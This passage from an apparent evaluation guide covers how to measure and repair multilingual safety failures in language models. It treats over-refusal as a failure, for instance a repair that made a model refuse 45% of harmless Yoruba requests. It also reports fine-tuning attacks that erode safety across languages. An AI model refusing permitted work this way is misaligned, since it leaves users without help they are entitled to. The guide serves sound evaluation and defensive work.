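Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the requests received different verdicts in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single answer matched the verdict from repeated answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The Stanford group found that models answer less consistently in low-resource languages, so tests in those languages may need even more answers per request.

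Setting the temperature to 0 would reduce this variation, but the test would no longer measure the model as people use it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends keeping the temperature unchanged and averaging several answers to each request. In an example where the chance of an unsafe answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across requests, averaging four answers per request instead of one halves the variance of the result. More answers can reduce the single-answer variance by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of requests.

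Five answers to each of 300 requests are therefore not 1,500 independent results. Translations of the same request aren't independent either. Miller calculated the uncertainty of a model's score on MGSM, the maths test with 250 questions in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62 points, about what 700 independent questions would give.

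### When two unsafe rates are comparable

Even a careful statistical comparison of two rates is of little use if they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and the test measures that quantity accurately.

A published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the rates were measured differently. The first was based on the most harmful of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of an unsafe answer has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts, so the gap is weak evidence that the first method works better. A team checking a fix should use the same number of answers, counting rule, temperature and system prompt for the model before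 and after the fix.

The second condition fails when the requests aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had classed as banned political activity, and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. It also fails when the judge makes different errors on the two models. If *u* is the true unsafe rate, *t* the judge's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, then on average:

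$$
\text{measured rate} = t\,u + f\,(1-u)
$$

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems each give unsafe answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured rates of unsafe answers are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge caught 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

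A repair can cause the same problem by changing how a model words its answers, so native speakers should label answers from the model before and after the repair without knowing which version wrote them. The team can then use *t* and *f* for each version and language to solve the formula for *u*.

### Testing many languages at once

If a team tests a useless fix in 20 languages at the usual 5% threshold, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one language will wrongly appear to improve. Holm's correction reduces this risk. It uses each language's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the fix did nothing. With five languages, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one misses its threshold. That language and all those after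 it don't count as improved.

The correction can matter even with large tests. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied it to nine models' scores on a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

Correcting for multiple tests also makes real damage harder to detect. A team should apply the correction when it claims an improvement, but treat any sign of damage in the uncorrected results as a reason to retest that language.

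### Looking for side effects

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) score a model by its refusal rate for harmful requests minus its refusal rate for harmless ones, so that it can't score well by refusing everything. A model that refused all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones would score 100 points. AdaSteer, an existing method for strengthening refusals, averaged only 6.8 in their tests because it refused so many harmless requests.

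Knowledge and fluency need the same before-and-after comparison, because a model may cause less harm only because it has become worse at everything. A test that finds no statistically significant drop may have been too small to detect one. It is better to set the largest acceptable drop in advance, such as 3 points, and check that the whole margin of error stays within that limit.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such limits with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. If the null test keeps finding differences, the procedure is faulty.

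### A worked check

In this invented case, an assistant gives too much help with fraud in every language its developers have tested. They fine-tune it on English refusals mixed with harmless requests and hold out the five languages in the table above. Before testing, they decide that the unsafe-response rate must fall in every language, over-refusal must not rise by more than 3 points, and comprehension must not fall by more than 3 points.

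They collect five answers from each version to each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, and give each request the verdict that the judge reaches on at least three of the five. Native speakers find that the judge makes about the same errors on both versions. "Understood" is the share of harmful requests that the model can summarise correctly in English.

| Language | Unsafe, of 400 | Fixed / newly unsafe | p-value | Harmless requests refused | Understood |
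|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | 48 → 8 | 42 / 2 | below 0.001 | 4% → 5% | 99% → 99% |
| Dutch | 44 → 12 | 35 / 3 | below 0.001 | 4% → 5% | 99% → 99% |
| Vietnamese | 42 → 14 | 33 / 5 | below 0.001 | 5% → 6% | 97% → 97% |
| Russian | 34 → 22 | 19 / 7 | 0.029 | 4% → 5% | 98% → 98% |
| Korean | 36 → 31 | 14 / 9 | 0.40 | 5% → 6% | 96% → 96% |
| Yoruba | 50 → 22 | 34 / 6 | below 0.001 | 6% → 45% | 85% → 48% |

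The fix passes in Dutch and Vietnamese. In Dutch, the new version refuses 10 harmless requests that the old one answered and answers 6 that the old one refused. Refusals rise by a net 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −1 to just under 3, which is within the limit. The Vietnamese figures are similar.

Russian would pass if it were tested alone, but its p-value is the fourth-smallest of the five held-out languages, so it misses Holm's threshold of 0.025. The developers calculate that they would need about 565 requests to confirm a 3-point fall in the rate of unsafe responses, so they run 600 new ones. The repair changes 30 responses from unsafe to safe and 11 from safe to unsafe, which gives a p-value of 0.004, and the developers accept the improvement.

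In Korean, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so there is no good evidence that the English examples helped.

The Yoruba result looks like a success if the developers count only unsafe answers. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 320 to 364, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 24 to 180, so the difference between the two rates fell from 74 points to 46. Sorting the harmful requests by whether the repaired model understood them shows why:

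| Yoruba harmful requests | Number | Refused | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood after the repair | 190 | 158 → 160 | 23 → 21 |
| Not understood after the repair | 210 | 162 → 204 | 27 → 1 |

The model didn't understand the request in 42 of the 44 extra refusals. On requests it understood, it was about as unsafe as before. Its accuracy on Yoruba knowledge questions also fell from 52% to 31%.

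The developers reject this version, because the same weights serve every language and Yoruba speakers would get a much worse assistant. They add Korean refusals and a broad set of ordinary Yoruba conversations to the training data, train again from the original model and repeat the whole check. Korean and Yoruba are no longer held out, so Japanese and Igbo replace them. If every language then passes, the repair is complete for the languages they tested.

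### When later training undoes a repair

A repaired model may be trained further, for example when a customer adapts it to a new task, and this could affect its behavior in more than one language. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning in one language weakened two models' safety in all nine languages tested.

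Training on harmless data can weaken safety too. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 ordinary examples, translated into eight other languages. The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests in English, by the language of the training examples.

| Model | Before | English examples | Portuguese examples | Hindi examples |
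|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests, so its lower compliance with harmful ones probably doesn't mean it became safer. The effect can differ by test language within one model. After training on Hindi examples, Llama complied with more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi (13.7%, down from 23.0%). The larger models, with 3 to 4 billion weights, generally changed less, but Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on Portuguese.

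Tests in English can miss safety damage that fine-tuning causes in other languages. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They tested it on the same 291 harmful requests before and after, and repeated the training three times. A safety classifier flagged 17.9% of the Korean answers after fine-tuning, up from 5.2%, but there was no clear change in English. Leaving Korean out of the training data made no difference, and the rate also rose in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, which were never in the training data.

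The classifier overestimated the problem. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one training run without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. A fourth reader, one of the researchers, found no clear rise. The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the classifier flagged also rose by 5.5 points after training, so part of the rise it measured probably came from a change in style.

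These studies began with models' ordinary safety training. None tested whether a targeted repair made in one language would last, but a team has little reason to assume that its own repair would hold up better. It should repeat the check after every round of fine-tuning, in all the languages it serves and the held-out ones, and test the exact version it plans to release. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety results.

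Nikkumbh and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by taking 47 of the model's own refusals and adding five copies of each to the harmless training data. In two runs, the classifier flagged only 6.2% of Korean answers. But the model refused about 15% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6% for the original model. The added refusals also came from the same benchmark as the test.

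## Releasing a model to speakers of many languages

A model rarely passes every test in every language, so the deployer (the company or public body that puts the model into a product) has to decide where it is good enough. One decision per language is usually not enough, because a model can be reliable for one use and unreliable for another in the same language.

In an invented example, a city assistant gives office opening hours and explains who can claim housing benefit. Before testing it, the city decides that 90% of benefit answers must be correct and complete, because a wrong or incomplete answer could cause a claimant to miss a deadline and lose money.

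| Language | Opening hours correct | Benefit answers correct and complete | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 94% | Offer both |
| Spanish | 99% | 81% | Offer opening hours; answer benefit questions with the official Spanish page and a link to staff |
| Yoruba | 93% | 52% | Show opening hours from a checked translation; send benefit questions to an interpreter |

The city also has to choose which gap to repair first. Suppose that each month it answers 100,000 questions in Spanish, 2% of them wrongly, and 1,000 in Yoruba, 20% of them wrongly. Spanish speakers get 2,000 wrong answers and Yoruba speakers get 200. If the city looks only at the totals, it will put all its repair work into Spanish, even though a Yoruba speaker is ten times as likely to get a wrong answer. Setting a maximum error rate for each language would prevent this.

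People can still write to a model in languages left off its supported list, and it will usually answer. The product therefore needs a rule for those messages, such as a fixed reply in the user's language that says where to get help. Safety tests should still cover unsupported languages.

### What developers publish

Published scores can help a deployer shortlist models. Anthropic's developer guide *Multilingual support* gives results for four current Claude models on Global MMLU, a knowledge test, as percentages of each model's English score.

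| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Relative scores make the gaps look small. If a model answers 92% of questions correctly in English, a relative score of 87.0% in Yoruba means it answers 80% correctly, so wrong answers rise from 8% to 20%. With a relative score of 98.5%, they would rise only to about 9.4%. A company could reasonably use Haiku for Spanish and a larger model for Yoruba, though Yoruba text takes more tokens, so it costs more to process.

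The table gives little information about how well a model writes, which requests it refuses or whether it replies in the right language. Anthropic ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, so a product that uses a lower setting may do worse. Anthropic advises developers to test the languages they need.

It also advises them to name the reply language in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model. If users pick a language from a menu, the program can insert their choice there. It recommends submitting text in its native script too, but this is harder to do in a chat product. Many of Agaram's visitors typed Tamil in Latin letters, so a deployer needs to test the scripts that people use.

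Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish or Arabic, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which shows the risk of leaving a model to infer the language. In one test, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. Its internal activity suggested that it had classified the user as a Russian speaker within the first few words. Specifying the reply language might have prevented this, but Anthropic doesn't report trying it on these cases.

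The same system card breaks down safety results for seven languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmless reply, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Language | Opus 4.6, unsafe | Opus 4.6, over-refusal | Sonnet 4.5, unsafe | Sonnet 4.5, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% | 1.40% | 0.04% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% | 1.81% | 0.07% |
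| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% | 2.66% | 0.14% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% | 1.54% | 0.09% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% | 2.08% | 0.13% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% | 2.91% | 0.08% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% | 1.96% | 0.06% |

English was the least safe language for Opus 4.6 and the safest for Sonnet 4.5, so the pattern can reverse even between two models from the same developer. Opus 4.6 also refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English. All these rates are low, and Anthropic considers the test nearly saturated, meaning recent models do too well on it for the results to reveal much. Anthropic built a harder set of 140,000 prompts but ran it only in English, so the card doesn't show whether harder requests would widen the gaps.

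Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, came out seven months later. It covers the same seven languages but in less detail, combining their results for harmful requests. The model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of these requests through the API, the interface that other companies build on, with no system prompt. The figure was 99.53% on Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

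The gap between those two figures matters to companies that build on the API without adding their own safety instructions, because they start from the lower one. One language could also score well below the pooled rate. For example, if seven equally weighted languages averaged 94.67% and six of them scored 96%, the seventh would score 86.7%. The pooled rate also doesn't show whether the system prompt helps equally in Hindi and English. A deployer can find out by running the same requests in each language with and without its own system prompt.

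OpenAI and Google have published comparable figures for earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) lists knowledge scores by language, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro model card (2025) gives an average across languages.

### Election answers in Spanish

Tests by outside groups can reveal gaps that a knowledge score misses. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and online manipulation, tested six models on voting in ten US states. For each state, they asked 15 ordinary questions and five based on false or misleading claims, in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources.

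On those questions, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 dropped least, from 89% to 82%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-highest English score, 84%, but dropped more than 20 points in Spanish. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark also dropped more than 20 points. A deployer that chose a model by its English score would have missed these drops.

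Most of the gap came from omissions. A Spanish answer might explain how to vote by mail but leave out the deadline, or not mention that a voter without the right identification can cast a provisional ballot. Outdated and inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. On the simple question of whether a person can vote by mail, only 42% of Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

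The models rejected false claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, so they had hardly any language gap in this use despite a large one in another. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that this result may not extend to local rumours that the press hasn't covered, since most of the claims they used were well known.

The overall gap is too large to be chance, but the figures for single models are less certain. The researchers asked each question once, and GPT-5.5 gave 134 good answers out of 150 in English and 123 in Spanish. Treating those answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 15 points for the drop. The researchers also picked states with recent rule changes, where models are more likely to be wrong, and tested five of the six models through an API instead of the app that voters use.

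Fortune (2024) reported that in an earlier test, more than half of the Spanish answers to election questions contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English answers. The two studies used different questions and grading, so comparing their results can't show how much models have improved.

### Repairing the election answers

Missing web searches may explain part of the ISD result, since a model that cites no sources has probably not searched the web. Only about a third of the answers without a cited source were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. On the questions with false claims, about one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with 3% of English ones. A developer could require the model to search official election sites for every voting question in any language.

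A developer could test whether this would be enough by giving the model the same official pages and asking each question in both languages. If the Spanish answers became as complete as the English ones, the search was the problem. If they still left out deadlines, the developer could add a checklist of required details to the system prompt or train the model on complete Spanish answers. De la Fuente and colleagues doubt that general improvements to models will close the gap, and they recommend holding answers in other languages to the same standard of completeness as English ones.

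A classifier that recognises voting questions would be more useful than a safety classifier, since it could trigger the search. A safety classifier wouldn't help much, because an answer without a deadline contains nothing harmful to flag.

Some errors were unrelated to Spanish. Every model except Gemini gave an outdated Arizona deadline for confirming a signature, which suggests that the current rule was hard to find online. A better source would fix this error, and election offices can help by removing old pages.

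Anthropic and OpenAI had formed partnerships with DemocracyWorks to improve their models' election answers, but ISD says the answers it collected in June 2026 may not fully reflect the results of that work. Only repeating the test in both languages would show whether the partnerships helped Spanish speakers as much as English speakers.

### Antisemitism in Persian

The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, in English and Persian, about antisemitism and the war in Iran. In *Lost in Translation* (March 2026), it reported that all four were less likely to name and reject antisemitism in Persian.

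The report gives examples instead of scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. When a question used a Persian adjective that attributes bad behaviour to Jewishness, Gemini called the term antisemitic in its English answers but mostly discussed national interests and strategy in its Persian ones. When asked whether Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok called this a conspiracy theory in English but said in Persian that he was not one "in the strictest sense".

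Some of the differences were factual. Gemini's English answers mentioned American casualties in the war, while its Persian answers treated US involvement as hypothetical. ADL found nearly 300 links in ChatGPT's English answers and none in its Persian ones.

The evidence for the softer tone is weaker than the evidence for the missing links. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English before the researchers analysed them, and a machine translation can easily make a firm sentence sound vague. A native speaker checked only 20 answers. ADL also reports 800 answers, but the design it describes, with eight questions asked ten times each of four models in two languages, would give 640. A stronger test would have Persian speakers grade the original answers against written criteria, without knowing which model wrote them.

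The report includes no response from the four developers. ADL argues that models should use the knowledge they show in English when they answer in Persian, but the outdated answers and the softer language need different fixes. A product rule that triggers a web search for current events in every language could fix many of the outdated answers. It would do little about the softer language, because Persian sources may use the offensive adjective without comment.

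Training is the more likely fix for that. ADL notes that the adjective is common in everyday Persian, so even data labelers who are native speakers may not think to flag it. A developer would have to give them explicit instructions and include harmless questions about the word in the training data, such as what it means or where it comes from. A classifier could detect the word, but blocking every message that contains it would also stop people from asking about it.

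Anthropic has reduced a similar gap through training. Its earlier models sometimes stayed closer to a government's official position when they answered political questions in that country's language. When asked in Chinese whether Tibet is part of China, Sonnet 4.5 said yes and did not indicate that this is disputed. After what Anthropic calls targeted interventions, Opus 4.5 described the positions of the Chinese government, the Tibetan government-in-exile and other countries.

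Anthropic used a model judge to rate how far answers agreed with official positions in four countries. The gap between English and the local language was much smaller in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, then grew slightly in Opus 4.6. Anthropic had already found the problem in all four countries, and it doesn't say which languages it trained on. The result shows that training can reduce this kind of failure, but not that the improvement carries over to languages left out of the training.

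### When a difference in tone is a failure

Deference to a government changes what the user learns. Many other differences between languages are subtler, and it is harder to say whether anyone should remove them. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in which people asked for help with subjective tasks, about 5,000 for each combination of three Claude models and 20 languages.

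A Claude model checked each conversation for 339 values, such as encouragement and accuracy. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and combined them into four scales. One runs from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution. To isolate the effect of language, they adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

Claude differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often praised the user's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

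These are average tendencies, and they are a poor guide to any single reply. The four scales together account for about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models studied, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out a language bias in them. If that model labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, part of the measured difference comes from the labeling. Having Hindi speakers label a sample would test this.

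Anthropic doesn't promise a fix, because it isn't sure how much of the variation between languages is desirable. Its example is two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

A difference in tone between languages is suitable adaptation if users learn the same facts and would make the same decision, and a failure otherwise. If a business plan has a serious cash-flow problem, for example, a Hindi answer can praise the idea warmly before explaining the problem, but it fails if it omits the problem or mentions it so gently that readers miss it. A deployer can check this by asking native speakers to read the feedback, list the plan's flaws and say whether they would invest.

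By this test, the Farsi refusals that open with an explanation are suitable, because the user still learns that the model won't help. DeepSeek fails when it writes the apology letter in Chinese, because the woman gets different help depending on her language. The offensive Persian adjective is a harder case. A Persian answer doesn't need to condemn it in the same words as an English one, but an answer that never mentions the prejudice behind it leaves out something the user should know.

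If the tone itself is the problem, the system prompt is the easiest place to start. Deployers could use it to instruct the model to list the main weaknesses of any plan before its strengths. A safety classifier isn't suited to this because a warm answer breaks no rule. Training may be necessary if the instruction doesn't work in every language. Anthropic lists steering the model's values through training or system prompts as a question for future work, so deployers have to test any such instruction themselves.

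### What to tell users and when to involve a person

A general warning that the model makes mistakes gives users little to act on. A useful notice, written in the user's own language, describes the specific weakness and offers an alternative. For the Spanish election answers, the notice could say that deadlines may be missing and link to the state's official page in Spanish.

Even a good notice can't make up for a serious omission, because a voter who doesn't know that provisional ballots exist won't realize that the answer left them out. If an omission could cause someone to lose a vote, a benefit or medical care, the deployer should turn off free-form answers on that subject in the language where the model is weak and show checked text instead.

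Other cases should go to a person. Reasonable triggers include signs that the user may be in danger, a request that the model has misunderstood twice, and a decision with legal or medical consequences in a language where the model did poorly. These triggers have to work in each language, or a Tamil speaker who needs help may never reach a person.

The person who takes over a conversation from the model also has to speak the user's language. If the product handles 20,000 Tamil conversations a week and passes 3% of them to staff, that is 600 conversations. At ten minutes each, they take 100 hours, or nearly three full-time employees. A deployer that can't hire these employees could arrange interpreters or scheduled calls, or limit the product to uses that rarely need a person. In emergencies, the product should immediately show a local helpline instead of promising a call back.

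### What to monitor

Tests before release can't cover everything people will write, so a deployer needs to keep measuring afterwards and should track results separately for each language. An overall average will not reveal a problem in a language that accounts for few conversations. If 1% of conversations are in Yoruba and the unsafe-response rate there jumps from 1% to 11%, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

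Some signs are cheap to count automatically:

- replies in a language the user didn't choose
- refusals
- answers without a source on subjects that need one
- conversations passed to a person
- users who switch to English partway through

The last of these can reveal failures that users don't complain about, because someone who gets a poor answer in Yoruba may just try again in English. None of these counts is proof of a failure, since refusals, for example, might rise because more people are asking for harmful things. Native speakers should therefore read a random sample of conversations in each language as well as the flagged ones. For languages with few users, it works better to read a fixed number of conversations per month than a fixed percentage, which could amount to only two or three.

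A deployer also needs to repeat its tests when the world changes. Some of the wrong election answers had been correct before a court ruling or a new law. Average tone may also shift when the model changes. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 conversations were on average 0.24 standard deviations more cautious than the overall average, and suggests measuring such profiles before and after release. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than about 59% of all conversations. Users might not notice such a shift in one reply, but over thousands of replies it could affect the overall impression a product gives.

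The deployer should decide in advance what it will switch off if a serious failure occurs. It can often disable one use of the model in one language within minutes and leave the rest of the product running while it looks for the cause.

### What the rules ask for

Few rules deal directly with how well a model works in different languages. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which AI developers made at India's AI summit in February 2026, include a pledge to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures. The commitments are voluntary and apply only to the companies that made them. A deployer can still cite them when asking its supplier for results by language, including a breakdown of the safety figures that system cards report only as pooled results.

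The EU's Digital Services Act is binding, but its language reporting duty covers only very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least every six months, these platforms must publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language and those moderators' language skills. They must also report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy in each language.

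The duty applies to services that publish users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces. It doesn't apply to a developer just because a platform uses its model, or to a company whose assistant only chats privately with customers. Arabic, Turkish and Catalan have millions of speakers in the EU, but they are not official EU languages, so a platform can leave them out of the breakdown.

Accuracy figures in such reports can also mislead. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.5% accurate. To know how well it protects Greek speakers, a platform needs the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate in Greek. Smaller companies that the law doesn't cover can collect the same two figures for every language they serve.
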